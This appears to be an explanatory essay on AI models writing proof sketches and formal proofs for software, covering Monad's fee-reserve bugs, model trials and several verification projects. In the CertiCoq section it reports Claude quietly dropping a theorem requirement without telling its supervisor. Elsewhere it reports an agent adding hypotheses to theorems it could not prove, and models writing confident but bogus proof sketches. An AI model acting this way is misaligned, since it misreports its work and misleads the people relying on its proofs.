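A more complicated bug arose in the C++ code after the proof about the model was finished. Monad executes transactions in parallel, so a transaction may use a balance that an earlier transaction in the same block is about to change. The software records the assumptions about balances used in each transaction and later checks them against the real values. If any were wrong, it runs the transaction again.

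At first, the software reran a transaction whenever a balance that the transaction had read changed. This was often unnecessary, since a transaction that pays out 1 MON will succeed whether the account holds 100 MON or 99. The engineers changed the software to record only a minimum in such cases, such as "at least 1 MON", and adjust the final balance afterwards. Meanwhile, the reserve check was being developed in a separate branch of the code. It read the balance from before the transaction but did not properly record that its result depended on that balance.

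For example, suppose that Alice's delegated account holds 15 MON, that one transaction takes out 3 MON, and that the next takes out 4. The second should fail the reserve check, because it would leave only 8 MON. But if the software runs it early, using the balance of 15 MON, it leaves 11 and passes. The software has recorded only that the account must hold at least 4 MON. The real balance after the first transaction is 12, which is enough, so the software lowers the final balance from 11 to 8 without repeating the reserve check. If consensus has already accepted a transaction from Alice with a fee of 9 MON, she cannot pay that fee.

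The bug crashed one computer on Monad's test network. The others kept running because the bug appears only with certain timings. Category Labs fixed it long before the public launch.

In June 2026, Category Labs tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could find the bug at a high effort setting. Given the faulty C++ code and the design document, Claude missed the bug in repeated trials, and the only C++ bug it reported was not real. The company then gave it a formal Rocq specification of the function and asked for a detailed pen-and-paper proof sketch. Claude missed the bug again and wrote a bogus sketch. When the next prompt in the same chat asked for a counterexample, Claude found the bug, before it had attempted a Rocq proof.

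No correct sketch was possible because the function did not meet its specification. Gross imagined asking a model why a program has a property and getting back a basically correct skeleton, but his proposal leaves out the case where the program lacks the property. Claude could work out that the function failed its specification, as the next prompt showed, but someone who had stopped after the sketch would have had a plan for an impossible proof.

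### The delayed-threshold bug

Category Labs tested more models on a bug in a planned feature that would let users choose their own threshold instead of 10 MON. Consensus cannot detect that a program has changed a threshold without running the program, so the design delayed each change by K blocks, where K (currently 3) is the number of blocks by which consensus can run ahead of execution. This delay was too short for increases. If someone raised a threshold in block n, then between blocks n + K and n + 2K consensus could accept transactions whose senders could not pay the fees.

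Suppose Alice, whose account is delegated, raises her threshold from 2 to 10 MON in block 100, and the new threshold applies from block 103. When consensus considers block 104, it uses the balances after block 101, when Alice had 20 MON. It allows her up to 10 MON in fees and accepts a transaction with a fee of 8 MON. But the old threshold still applied in block 102, so execution let a program take 18 MON from her account, leaving her with 2 MON and unable to pay the fee. Category Labs' *Coq model of reserve balance and proof of safety* avoids the problem by capping the estimate of what she can pay in fees at the threshold in force at each block along the way, which would limit Alice to 2 MON.

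All the models in the following trials received the faulty design document, and all ran at the highest effort setting available at the time.

| Date (2026) | Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 in Codex | design and prove its own version in Rocq, compare it with the document, then look for a counterexample | found the bug at the last step |
| March | GPT-5.4 in Codex | review | found the bug |
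| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | review | missed it |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | attempt a Rocq proof | found the bug |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | review | missed it and reported bugs that did not exist |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | review, with the company's earlier Rocq proof for another design also supplied | found it with that proof's help |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | review | found the bug |

In the January trial, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, extended the existing Rocq model to allow changing thresholds and proved fee solvency again with almost no help. Category Labs then asked it to compare its design with the one in the document. Codex correctly answered that its own design was less permissive, accepting fewer transactions, but it did not mention that the document's design was too permissive to be safe. When Category Labs asked directly for a counterexample, Codex found one on the first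 attempt.

Codex answered the question it was given, which was about permissiveness and not about bugs, but it had enough information to flag a possible bug. If a design with a proof rejects a transaction that another design accepts, either the first is needlessly strict or the second is unsafe. Codex had a valid proof for its own design but gave no warning about the other.

Category Labs sees a pattern in the table, with newer model versions finding the bug without attempting a proof and earlier versions finding it only by attempting one. The evidence is essentially one comparison, between Claude Opus 4.6, which missed the bug in review but found it through a proof attempt, and Opus 4.8, which found it in review. OpenAI's models can't be compared this way because nobody gave GPT-5.2 a plain review. Category Labs itself considers the trials too few for definite conclusions.

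It also cannot rule out that the newer models' training data included earlier proofs or chats about the bug. This matters for Opus 4.8 because Category Labs had discussed the bug with Opus 4.6 three months before. The company had never discussed the parallel-execution bug with any of Anthropic's models, and Opus 4.8 did not find that bug in review.

Reviews have probably improved since June. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July. In one test from Anthropic's December study of logic bugs, models reviewed code without being told which rule the code should follow. Help Net Security reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found five of the 21 bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory explains only part of the difference, because of the nine bugs that no model could recall, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

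### What changes when the prompt asks for a counterexample

Claude found the bug in the C++ function only at the third prompt. One likely reason is that a request for a proof sketch presupposes that the code is correct. The model has to argue that the function meets its specification, and where the code does not support the next step, it can fill the gap with a plausible sentence. If the prompt asks for a counterexample instead, that gap is where the model should look for an input that breaks the code.

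The trial does not isolate this effect. The request for a counterexample came second, so Claude had already worked through the code once, and the request was a hint that something was wrong. Category Labs does not report what Claude does when asked for a counterexample to a correct function. Claude might invent one, as Gemini invented bugs in its review. But an invented counterexample is easier to expose than a bogus proof, because someone can follow the one execution it describes and check whether it breaks the specification.

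Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, a newsletter article, reports a similar contrast for code that models had written themselves. In 3,000 trials, five models wrote programs prone to ten common kinds of failure and then reviewed them. They caught the critical failure 13% of the time in an ordinary review and every time when asked what could break. In one example, a program that retries failed requests makes every computer wait the same length of time, so they all retry at once and overload the server again. The models explained this fully when asked what would happen if 1,000 clients used the program at the same time. But that question nearly gives the answer away, so the 100% rate is weak evidence of what a general request for counterexamples would achieve.

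A second likely reason is that the formal specification gave Claude a definite claim to refute. In a review, Claude has to decide for itself what counts as a bug. The reserve check compared balances with the threshold, as the design required, so a reviewer could easily conclude that it was right. The specification required the function to agree with the proved model, so Claude could refute the claim by finding one execution where the two disagreed. The specification was not enough by itself, though, because Claude also had it when it wrote the bogus sketch.

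Asking Claude Opus 4.8 to look for bugs was not enough by itself either. Another function in Monad's C++ code computes a hash, a sort of fingerprint, of two neighbouring 32-byte slots of data. It did this by reading 64 bytes from the start of the first slot. C++ does not allow a program to reach one array through a pointer into another, and compilers may assume that no program does so. The justification "reading 64 bytes from the first slot covers both" sounds right because the slots are next to each other in memory, but it leaves out this rule. In a small program with the same fault, a compiler's optimisations made a function return 123 when the value in memory was 0. Category Labs found the fault while proving that the code matched its model. It had asked Claude to look specifically for this general kind of violation, known as undefined behaviour, and Claude had found none in that function.

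Anthropic's study gives better evidence about the two explanations, because it tried both methods with and without a stated rule. Claude Mythos 5's informal proofs found eight of the 21 bugs without the rule and all of them with it, while its code reviews found 11 and 20. Stating the rule therefore mattered much more than whether the model wrote proofs or a review. However, the model wrote the proofs to find inputs that triggered bugs, so it had no reason to assume the code was correct. Writing proofs this way also uncovered more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether programs can safely run in the kernel. Assuming the code is correct may do harm only when the proof is the end product.

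Writing the specification can itself expose bugs. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs*, a 2026 conference paper, describes an agent based on Codex that wrote and refined specifications for pKVM, the software that isolates virtual machines on Android. The specifications were ordinary C code that could run alongside the system. The agent found four substantial, previously unknown bugs, including some that could corrupt pKVM's own memory.

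Claude Opus 4.6 found the delayed-threshold bug while attempting a proof, which complicates the contrast between proofs and counterexamples. It was writing that proof in Rocq, which rejects any step that does not follow. In an informal proof, Opus 4.8 could write such a step and continue.

### The cost of trying to prove a false statement

A formal proof attempt can thus correct a bad sketch, but it can take a long time. Category Labs reports, from general experience and without figures, that Codex and Claude often spend days trying to prove something false, then find a counterexample immediately when someone asks for one. These delays matter for Kleppmann's argument that a model's nonsense does no harm because the checker rejects it. The checker prevents the false theorem from being accepted, but each rejection shows only that one attempted proof failed, so the agent can keep trying new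 lemmas without learning that the theorem is false.

A proof sketch that wrongly presents faulty code as correct therefore wastes every proof attempt until someone questions the statement being proved, and confident wording makes people less likely to question it.

In Fiducia, a programming-language project, the developer ran Claude on a Rocq proof for about four days and spent some $3,000 on more than 3,000 rounds of compiling and fixing. Five lemmas remained unproved at the end. The developer blames fragile intermediate lemmas rather than a false theorem, so the case shows only how expensive a long failed attempt can be. Category Labs can presumably spare such sums more easily than four weeks of an engineer's time. It now thinks that agents could do over 95% of the fee solvency proof, and that the whole proof would take less than a week.

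An agent that cannot prove a statement may also change it. *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), from UW PLSE, a programming-languages group at the University of Washington, describes how a researcher had an agent formalise theorems from a paper and the agent added hypotheses to some of them. When the researcher asked it to remove these, the agent tried to derive them from the original hypotheses and sometimes got stuck. A proof checker does not flag added hypotheses, so the researcher found them only by rereading the statements.

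Because of this, engineers at Category Labs now ask a model for a proof only after it finds no more counterexamples. They write the formal specification, ask for counterexamples, fix the design and ask again. Searching for counterexamples first makes sense because it is usually much quicker than proving, and finding one makes the proof attempt unnecessary.

However, even an automated search proves little when it finds no counterexample. In a later post, *From Invariants to Oracles*, Category Labs describes testing the code that handles deposits by people who help run the network. Its engineers wrote a simple reference program from the specification, then used a generator to run long sequences of random operations on both that program and the real code. Any difference in the results would be a counterexample. To test the generator, they planted bugs in the real code. It missed one that mattered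 only with more than 256 validators, the participants who vote on new blocks, because it never created that many. After the engineers made it occasionally create 260, it quickly caught the bug. They could find the gap because they knew which bug they had planted. When a model reports that it found no counterexample, nobody has a comparable record of the cases it considered.

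## What English guidance adds while a formal proof is being built

Claude's sketch for the faulty function in Monad's client could not have led to a proof, because the theorem was false. When a theorem is true, an English argument may save a prover a lot of searching or may only repeat what it would have found anyway. The earliest good evidence comes from competition mathematics, where researchers compared human and model arguments on the same problems.

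### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022) used 488 problems at high-school competition level, each with a formal statement for the proof assistant Isabelle. A person or a language model first drafts a proof in English. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, then turns the draft into a formal outline, a series of precise claims with their proofs left out. An automatic prover tries to supply the missing proofs, and the attempt succeeds only if it supplies them all.

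One problem was to show that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for any real number a. The English proof completes the square, and the outline follows it:

1. (a − 5/28)² = a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)².
2. A square is never negative, so 0 ≤ a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)².
3. Multiplying by 28 gives 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 25/28.
4. Since 25/28 < 1, it follows that 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 1.

Each line is routine algebra for the prover. The hard part is thinking of the number 5/28, and the draft supplies it.

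These are the results on the 244 test problems, with 100 outlines per problem:

| Method | Problems proved |
|---|---|
| Automatic prover alone | 20.9% |
| Outline without an English draft | 34.0% |
| Outline from a Codex draft | 35.3% |
| Outline from a draft by Minerva, Google's largest mathematical model | 38.9% |
| Outline from a human draft | 39.3% |

Human drafts and drafts from the best model, Minerva, worked about equally well, leading to 200 and 199 proofs respectively across all 488 problems. With twice as many outlines, Minerva's drafts led to slightly more proofs, 209 to 203, probably because Minerva had supplied 100 different drafts per problem and people only one. One olympiad problem was proved only with a Minerva draft. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the human proof left gaps too large for the prover to fill.

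The English drafts added only about five percentage points to the method's success rate. Most of its improvement over the prover alone came from outlines that Codex could write directly from the problem, without a draft.

An incorrect draft could still lead to a valid formal proof. Jiang and colleagues read 50 Minerva drafts that had led to valid formal proofs and found only 29 entirely correct. Of the other 21, 16 contained a clear error and five were nonsense that merely restated the conclusion. In 13 of these 21 cases, the final proof mostly did not follow the draft. In the other eight, Codex skipped the false steps or corrected them as it wrote the outline. A successful formal proof is therefore weak evidence that the explanation behind it was accurate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) likewise treats proving a theorem and faithfully translating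 a given proof of it as different aims.

### Stronger provers and harder problems

Provers can now solve nearly all of these test problems without a draft. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) reports solving 242 of the 244, using Lean versions of the problems and the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The system writes a *blueprint*, a graph of formal lemmas that lead to the theorem, and tries to prove the lemmas in parallel. When some proofs fail, it revises the graph and tries again.

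On harder problems, an English proof still made a large difference. Chung and colleagues gave the system English proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro for nine problems it had not solved, including the last two of the 244. It then solved all nine, succeeding one to four times on each. With the same settings but no English proof, it had failed in all 4 to 12 runs on each problem. *MechMath (2026)*, which describes another proving system, reports a similar effect in a smaller test, where its prover could not solve one of four Putnam competition problems without an informal proof.

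The nine problems show that a good plan helps, but not that the plan has to be in English or come from the model that writes the formal proof. The drafts came from Gemini, a different model, and reflected its mathematical ability. The comparison without drafts also included English, because the system's instructions require an English proof sketch for every lemma in the blueprint. The system in *LEAP* (2026) likewise drafts an informal argument before each formal attempt. Such systems vary mostly in where the plan comes from and how much of it they have at the start.

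Goedel-Architect can also revise bad plans. If the prover finds a counterexample to a lemma, it proves that the lemma is false, and the next revision of the blueprint has to repair it. This happened on 292 of 672 Putnam problems. One such lemma stated that doubling a number adds a zero to the end of its binary digits. This is true in ordinary notation, where 5 is 101 and 10 is 1010. But Lean's library lists the last digit first, so doubling 5 changes the list 1, 0, 1 to 0, 1, 0, 1, with the new zero at the front. The formal version of the lemma was therefore false. The revision corrected it and replaced the later steps that depended on it.

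Models are better at sketching proofs of recent results in theoretical computer science than at completing them. For *FormalTCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 143 theorems from 2025 and 2026 conference papers. Claude Opus 5's English proof sketches averaged 68.7 points out of 100, but it proved only 28.7% of the theorems in Lean within eight attempts. The two figures are on different scales. A language model also graded the sketches, so some may contain errors that Lean would have exposed. The models wrote their Lean proofs from the formal statement alone, so the results don't show how much a sketch would have helped.

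### Descriptions of what a program should do

The largest test of added English for programs, *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025), concerns a different sort of text. The paper published 12,504 formal specifications. In *vericoding*, a model receives a formal specification and writes both the program and the proof. Nine models had five attempts on most tasks and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

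| Language | Specifications | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 44% | GPT-5, 30.9% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% | GPT-5, 17.9% |

The success rates cover only tasks that passed quality checks, and the Lean rates also exclude about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications. The rates are not a clean comparison of the three languages because each had a different mix of tasks, many of them translated by models. Among the solved tasks that Bursuc and colleagues inspected by hand, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

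In a test on one group of tasks, from the Verina collection, adding English descriptions brought no statistically significant improvement, and the results were slightly worse on average. GPT-5's success rate in Dafny fell from 76.4% to 68.8%, and the share of Verus tasks that at least one model solved fell from 46.8% to 37.8%.

This is not evidence against justifications, because the descriptions state what the code should do, and the model already had that in a more precise form. One task in the benchmark is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits, last digit first. A description would presumably say just that, and the specification says it too: the value of the result must equal the sum of the two input values. A justification would have to explain how the program keeps track of the carry. If it works through the digits one by one, the invariant after k digits is

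value of the k digits written + carry × 2ᵏ = value of the first k digits of both inputs, added together.

Neither the description nor the specification mentions a carry. The model has to find the fact about the carry itself, and a good explanation of the code would include it.

The success rates are out of date. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74% of the Verina tasks in a version that requires loops and variables whose values change, using a tool that combines Lean with an SMT solver. That figure includes some tasks where the model proved that no program could meet the specification. The model also had far more attempts than the vericoding study allowed, with 16 agents per task and up to 32 turns each.

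### Asking a model to prove its own invariant

An ideal experiment would test a prover on the same program with a correct argument, a corrupted argument and no argument. No one seems to have run this experiment on programs yet. The closest is a May 2026 study of loop invariants, in which a model has to argue in English for an invariant that has already failed.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, built a tool called LORIS for existing C programs with a single loop. Here is a simplified version of their example, where m is positive:

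```
a := 0
j := 1
while j <= m do
    either  a := a + 1
    or      a := a - 1
    j := j + 1
```

The task is to prove that −m ≤ a ≤ m at the end. GPT-4o proposed the invariant that −(j − 1) ≤ a ≤ j − 1 and j ≥ 1. Both parts are true, but the invariant lacks the upper bound j ≤ m + 1. With m = 3, it allows the loop to end with j = 10 and a = 9. Justification B for the summation program had the same gap.

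When the researchers told the model only that its invariant was correct but insufficient, the model replaced the bound on a with −m ≤ a ≤ m. The proof has to establish that bound, but it doesn't work as an invariant because if a were already m, another pass could raise it to m + 1.

LORIS handles the failure in four steps:

1. The model writes an English proof of the condition that failed. Here it wrote that the loop ends when j > m, substituted j = m + 1 and derived the result.
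2. A model turns the main steps of this proof into logical implications. One of them was that j > m implies j = m + 1.
3. An SMT solver checks each implication separately. It rejected this one, since j could also be m + 2.
4. LORIS tells the model which step is wrong and why, and asks for a new invariant. The model added j ≤ m + 1, and the verification succeeded.

The sentence that LORIS rejected was true of the program, because j is m + 1 when the loop ends. The model's argument relied on a fact that the model had left out of the invariant. Having software check the written steps exposed the omission, so even an incomplete justification was useful. This depends on a faithful translation, however. If the translating model had added the missing bound to the implication, the solver would have accepted the step and LORIS would have reported no error. The verifier, Frama-C, would still have rejected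 the original invariant, so the mistake would have hidden a useful hint but could not have produced a false proof.

With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 programs, and 47 of another 50 that involve products or powers of variables. These totals include programs for which the model's first invariant was already good enough, so they don't measure what the English proofs added. The programs are also small, and a prover for a large system needs more than one invariant.

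*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, January 2026) describes a system that can be compared with and without guidance, although the guidance is general. Models add invariants and other annotations to existing Dafny programs, and the system retrieves strategies for proving things in Dafny that don't explain why the particular program works. With these strategies, Claude Sonnet 3.5 verified 86% of the programs in a collection called DafnyBench. *AxDafny* (2026) reports a rate of 76.2% without them. AxDafny, a later system, reached 92.0% with GPT-5.5 and no library of such strategies. As with the competition problems, a newer model could score high on the same test without the advice that had helped an older one.

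Failed proofs can also guide a model without any English argument. In WybeCoder, Lean turns the program and its invariants into separate obligations, and agents try to prove them. An agent can request a change if its obligation seems unprovable. The invariant needs to be stronger if the agent has too few facts to work with, and weaker if the agent has to prove something false. The system then revises the program and keeps the proofs that still apply. Gloeckle and colleagues found that only Gemini 3 Pro did better with the work divided this way. Opus 4.5 solved 66.7% of the tasks with this approach, but 74.1% when each agent worked on the whole task and read the error messages.

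### A compiler proof modelled on an earlier one

In larger projects, the plan may come from an existing formal proof. Zoe Paraskevopoulou's *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes such a case. In February 2026, she supervised Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, while it proved part of the CertiCoq compiler correct. CertiCoq translates programs written in Rocq's own language into C or WebAssembly. The compiler already existed, so Claude had to explain and verify code it had not written.

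This part puts programs into *administrative normal form* (ANF), which gives every intermediate result a name. For example, it turns f(g(x)) into "let a = g(x), let b = f(a), return b". The theorem is that the translated program gives the same result as the original.

As an alternative to this step, CertiCoq can translate programs into *continuation-passing style* (CPS), where each function receives the rest of the computation as an extra argument. Paraskevopoulou and Anvay Grover published a proof for CPS in 2021, after several months of work. Their proof requires only that the states of the original and translated programs be *logically related*, which roughly means that they lead to equivalent results. The natural approach is stricter and shows that whenever the original program takes a step, the translated program can reach exactly the translation of the new state. This fails for CPS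 because the translation adds steps of its own, and the translated program would sometimes have to go backwards to match.

Claude took the central idea of the ANF proof from the existing CPS proof. The first prompt named the files with the CPS proof and asked Claude to apply a similar technique to ANF. The finished proof has about 7,800 lines of Rocq, compared with 5,300 for CPS, and took about 96 hours. Paraskevopoulou had once started a proof for ANF by hand and given up because of its complexity. Claude got stuck when she first asked it to complete that partial proof, and succeeded only after starting again from the CPS proof.

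Many of her 114 prompts just named the next task or told Claude to continue. She explained the mathematics in only a few, but some of those mattered a lot. Claude's first version of the main theorem covered a translated piece of code on its own. She pointed out that the theorem has to hold whatever code comes afterwards, because otherwise a result about one piece can't be used in the proof about the whole program. As with the bound i ≤ n, the proof needed a stronger statement than the one that first came to mind.

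Another explanation concerned data structures that contain the same variable twice, such as the pair (x, x). The translation may use one name for both positions, so the proof has to show that positions with the same name hold equivalent values. Paraskevopoulou suggested deriving this from the definition of the translation and the fact that the original program always gives the same result. She asked Claude to check whether the approach worked before implementing it. She also told it to first make sure that a related lemma was true. Engineers at Category Labs similarly ask for counterexamples before proofs.

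Claude supplied most of the remaining reasoning. It often explained in English why a case of the main theorem should hold, then wrote the Rocq proof. According to Paraskevopoulou, when a proof had no gaps, its logic was typically sound and it needed only small technical corrections. These explanations are perhaps the closest any of these projects comes to the skeleton that Gross described, although Paraskevopoulou did not count how many were right. At least one was wrong because Claude had assumed that two result variables could never have the same name. The last two gaps in the main proof depended on this assumption. Two result variables can share a name, so Claude had to add a separate case.

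Claude had the most trouble with the file most similar to its CPS counterpart, which should have been the easiest. It copied the whole CPS proof and tried to remove the errors one at a time instead of adapting the argument. This took 132 compilations, and Paraskevopoulou finally corrected two commands by hand. She thinks her prompt may have been partly responsible, because it told Claude to create a similar file without explicitly asking it to adapt the proof.

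The template also failed in one place. The CPS proof covers programs that run forever by showing that the translated program takes at least as many steps as the original, but ANF can reduce the number of steps. For instance, applying one variable to another takes three steps in the original language and two after translation. Claude at first removed the requirement from the theorem without reporting the problem, and Paraskevopoulou discovered this only on reaching the final theorems. Claude later explained the obstacle correctly and gave a counterexample. The finished theorem covers only programs that stop.

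### Thirty-seven published algorithms

The CertiCoq proof had a close formal model, whereas a project at Eindhoven University of Technology started from descriptions of algorithms in the scientific literature. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (November 2026), Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering report that Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 helped them verify 37 algorithms, mostly graph algorithms. The resulting files contain over 74,000 lines of Dafny.

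Their procedure has ten steps:

| Steps | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Claude writes out the published algorithm as pseudocode and drafts a formal specification; a person reviews both, and software then blocks unapproved changes |
| 3–4 | software generates Dafny and Python versions, and random tests compare the Python version with the specification |
| 5–6 | Claude proposes invariants, tests them on the Python version and plans the lemmas |
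| 7–9 | Claude drafts the proof, repairs the parts that fail and reorganises it until Dafny accepts the whole file |
| 10 | the system stores the results and a record of the work for later proofs |

Steps 5 and 6 test a justification's central claims before anyone tries to prove them. One test checks whether an invariant is false in some state the program reaches. A second checks whether a true invariant is too weak, by taking a state from a real run, changing it in a way the invariant still allows, and running the loop body once.

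The LORIS example shows why both tests are useful. The statement −m ≤ a ≤ m is true in every run, so it passes the first test. For the second test, suppose m = 3 and the loop is starting its second iteration, with j = 2 and a = 1. Changing a to 3 keeps the statement true, but the next iteration can raise a to 4. So the invariant can be true before an iteration and false after it, even though the program never reaches the altered state. A third test removes parts of an invariant to see which matter.

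These tests cannot prove anything, but they catch false claims that would waste a prover's time. Wesselink and colleagues also run them on obligations that still fail after every attempt to make the proof easier for the solver. The statement was false in all seven such cases they examined.

Failures often changed the plan. The hardest of the finished algorithms was the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test, which determines whether a network stays connected after the removal of any two nodes. The specification describes removing nodes, but the algorithm explores the network along a tree, so the invariants have to connect the two. One invariant needed many revisions before it was both true and strong enough. Proofs for three other algorithms stalled for weeks and resumed only after the researchers built better tools for diagnosing the solver's difficulties.

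Wesselink and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was often arranging the proof for Dafny rather than the mathematics. In one proof, Dafny ran out of time on 36 obligations because the solver had too many facts to process at once. Hiding most of the definitions and revealing them only inside small lemmas solved the problem. An English argument that satisfies a mathematician would not mention any of this. This supports Gross's expectation that most of the work would be in turning a correct English explanation into a formal proof.

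The algorithms came from published descriptions, and Claude proposed the invariants and lemmas for the proofs. Early in the project, people suggested proof techniques and changed the strategy when Claude got stuck, sometimes with advice from another AI agent. Later, Claude could draw on its records of earlier proofs, and people mostly watched. Its most independent proof was of Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which finds the largest possible set of pairs in a network. People only chose the problem and monitored progress, but not all the ideas were Claude's, because it could consult a detailed human verification of the algorithm in Isabelle.

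Wesselink and colleagues acknowledge that all the algorithms are well known and probably appear in the models' training data. Claude may therefore have recalled existing arguments for their correctness. The project did not include new application code, which usually comes without such arguments. The researchers also did not compare their procedure with a version that lacked the written plan or the tests, so they cannot tell how much each contributed.

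People still guide Claude's proofs, even for published algorithms. The one unfinished proof, for an algorithm that divides a network into triconnected parts, had reached 16,658 lines by November. Claude had been proposing one conjecture after another without making progress. A discussion with its supervisors led to the idea of graphing which claims depend on which others. Claude did this and began proving the claims from the bottom up, which worked considerably better.

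## Large machine-checked projects and the faults they missed

The algorithms that the Eindhoven group verified had published definitions of what they should compute. Most software has no such definitions, so verifying it at scale first requires a source of specifications. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem used tests that programmers had already written as that source. Their project covered 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google programme that tests open-source software. The libraries' developers had written the code, Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them. Gross co-wrote Anthropic's account.

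### From fuzz tests to theorems

A *fuzz test* passes a string of bytes to a library, for instance by having an image decoder open the bytes as a picture. A program called a fuzzer runs the test repeatedly with different bytes and reports any that cause a crash. Nobody has to work out the right result for each input, because the library should not crash on any of them.

This expectation is already close to a theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property proved for each test, which amounts to this:

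*For every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.*

A fuzzer can only sample these inputs, because the number of possible inputs has over 150 million digits, but the theorem covers them all. The theorem can also cover faults other than crashes if the test contains suitable assertions. For example, a test could compress the input, decompress it and assert that the result equals the original.

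The researchers worked with each test compiled to machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design, and stated the expected outcome as a formal property of that code. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked it against the property. Where Claude found a bug, it patched the code and proved the property for the new version. The work took a few weeks.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. Even the lower figure works out to about 1.5 million lines per library and is more than half the minimum Gross had thought a proof about all of Linux might need.

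Keles gives two reasons for proving properties of machine code. Compilers have bugs, so a proof about the source code may not hold for the program that runs. A verifier for source code also needs a separate mathematical model of each programming language, whereas programs in all languages end up as the same machine instructions.

Starting from fuzz tests also avoids much of the translation that Kleppmann called a manageable risk. Property-based tests, which check a stated property on many generated inputs, are harder to use. For *FVSpec*, the company Galois collected 11,039 of them from Python projects and had language models turn them into Lean specifications. The models had to represent Python's behaviour in Lean and work out which property each test's code expressed, and they could go wrong at either step. Anthropic and Theorem needed much less interpretation, because "does not crash"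 means nearly the same thing for every program.

The project exposed hundreds of hidden bugs, according to RBC-Ukraine's Russian-language article *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. In one decompression routine, a counter could drop below its minimum, which could make the program write outside the permitted memory. Another program read out of bounds only if file operations came in a certain order. The bugs also included a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, and a logic error that let someone bypass a restriction on loading files.

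Neither EconoTimes nor RBC-Ukraine mentions English justifications in describing the procedure. Claude may well have planned its proofs in English, as it did for the CertiCoq compiler, but neither outlet reports how often such plans were right. The project is strong evidence that models can write very long program proofs when a checker rejects the bad ones. It provides almost no evidence on whether models start from a correct skeleton, as Gross had assumed.

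### What the theorems leave out

One of the bugs, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 MB of input and over 2 GB of memory. If the researchers had limited the theorem to inputs of up to 32 MB, they could have proved it for the decoder despite the bug. Any of the 123 libraries could still contain a fault that needs somewhat more than 64 MB of input to trigger.

The theorems also cover only the code that the tests run. A library may contain functions that no fuzz test calls, or that a test calls in only one way. EconoTimes notes that the guarantee does not rule out other bugs in the same libraries.

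The theorems also rely on a model of the environment, in which each program runs in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on an idealised RISC-V processor under an idealised Linux. The model doesn't cover errors like the one that crashed a computer on Monad's test network, which depend on the timing of several threads. Keles points out that someone still has to check whether the models of the processor and Linux match the real ones.

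Most users don't run RISC-V either. x86 is much more common, though harder to model, and an x86 compiler produces different machine code from the same source. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the two companies believe is the first published proof covering a complete x86 program of this sort running on Linux. The companies also combined language models with expert guidance, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last long.

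Omissions in the property being proved are the hardest to repair. An image decoder can show every picture upside down without crashing, and many programs with serious security flaws never crash either. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's December study of logic bugs, Claude found a flaw in the update process of Caliptra, a security component for chips, that could let a chip run unverified firmware. In the same study, fuzzing found none of 21 known logic bugs when the model had to infer the rule that the code should follow. A theorem taken from a fuzz test extends the test to every input, but it still misses any kind of wrong behaviour that the test doesn't check for.

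Where Claude patched a library, the theorem applies only to the patched version, so it does not protect people who still have the old one installed. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications that Claude could not prove, and has invited others to check them.

### Two faults in proved security software

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote the code, specifications and proofs together, whereas the library developers had written their code without a proof in mind. Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, used GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8 to produce encryption routines and programs for secure connections in SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for verification. A supervisor reviewed the results and gave strategic hints but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs.

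The collection, published in July 2026, has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proof obligations, all proved. A person wrote 1,800 of those lines, with 5,039 obligations, and agents wrote the other 75,900 or so, with 44,241 obligations. One encryption scheme took six hours of supervision, while a junior developer took about six weeks to do something similar by hand. Philipp estimates that agents cut the human effort by a factor of 20 to 40, though he calls this single comparison illustrative only.

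The agents proved that the hash functions and a few encryption routines produce results that match a mathematical model. For the encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum computers and for the connection protocols, they proved only that the program never causes a run-time error, such as an overflow or an access outside an array. Both serious defects that Philipp describes were in this second group.

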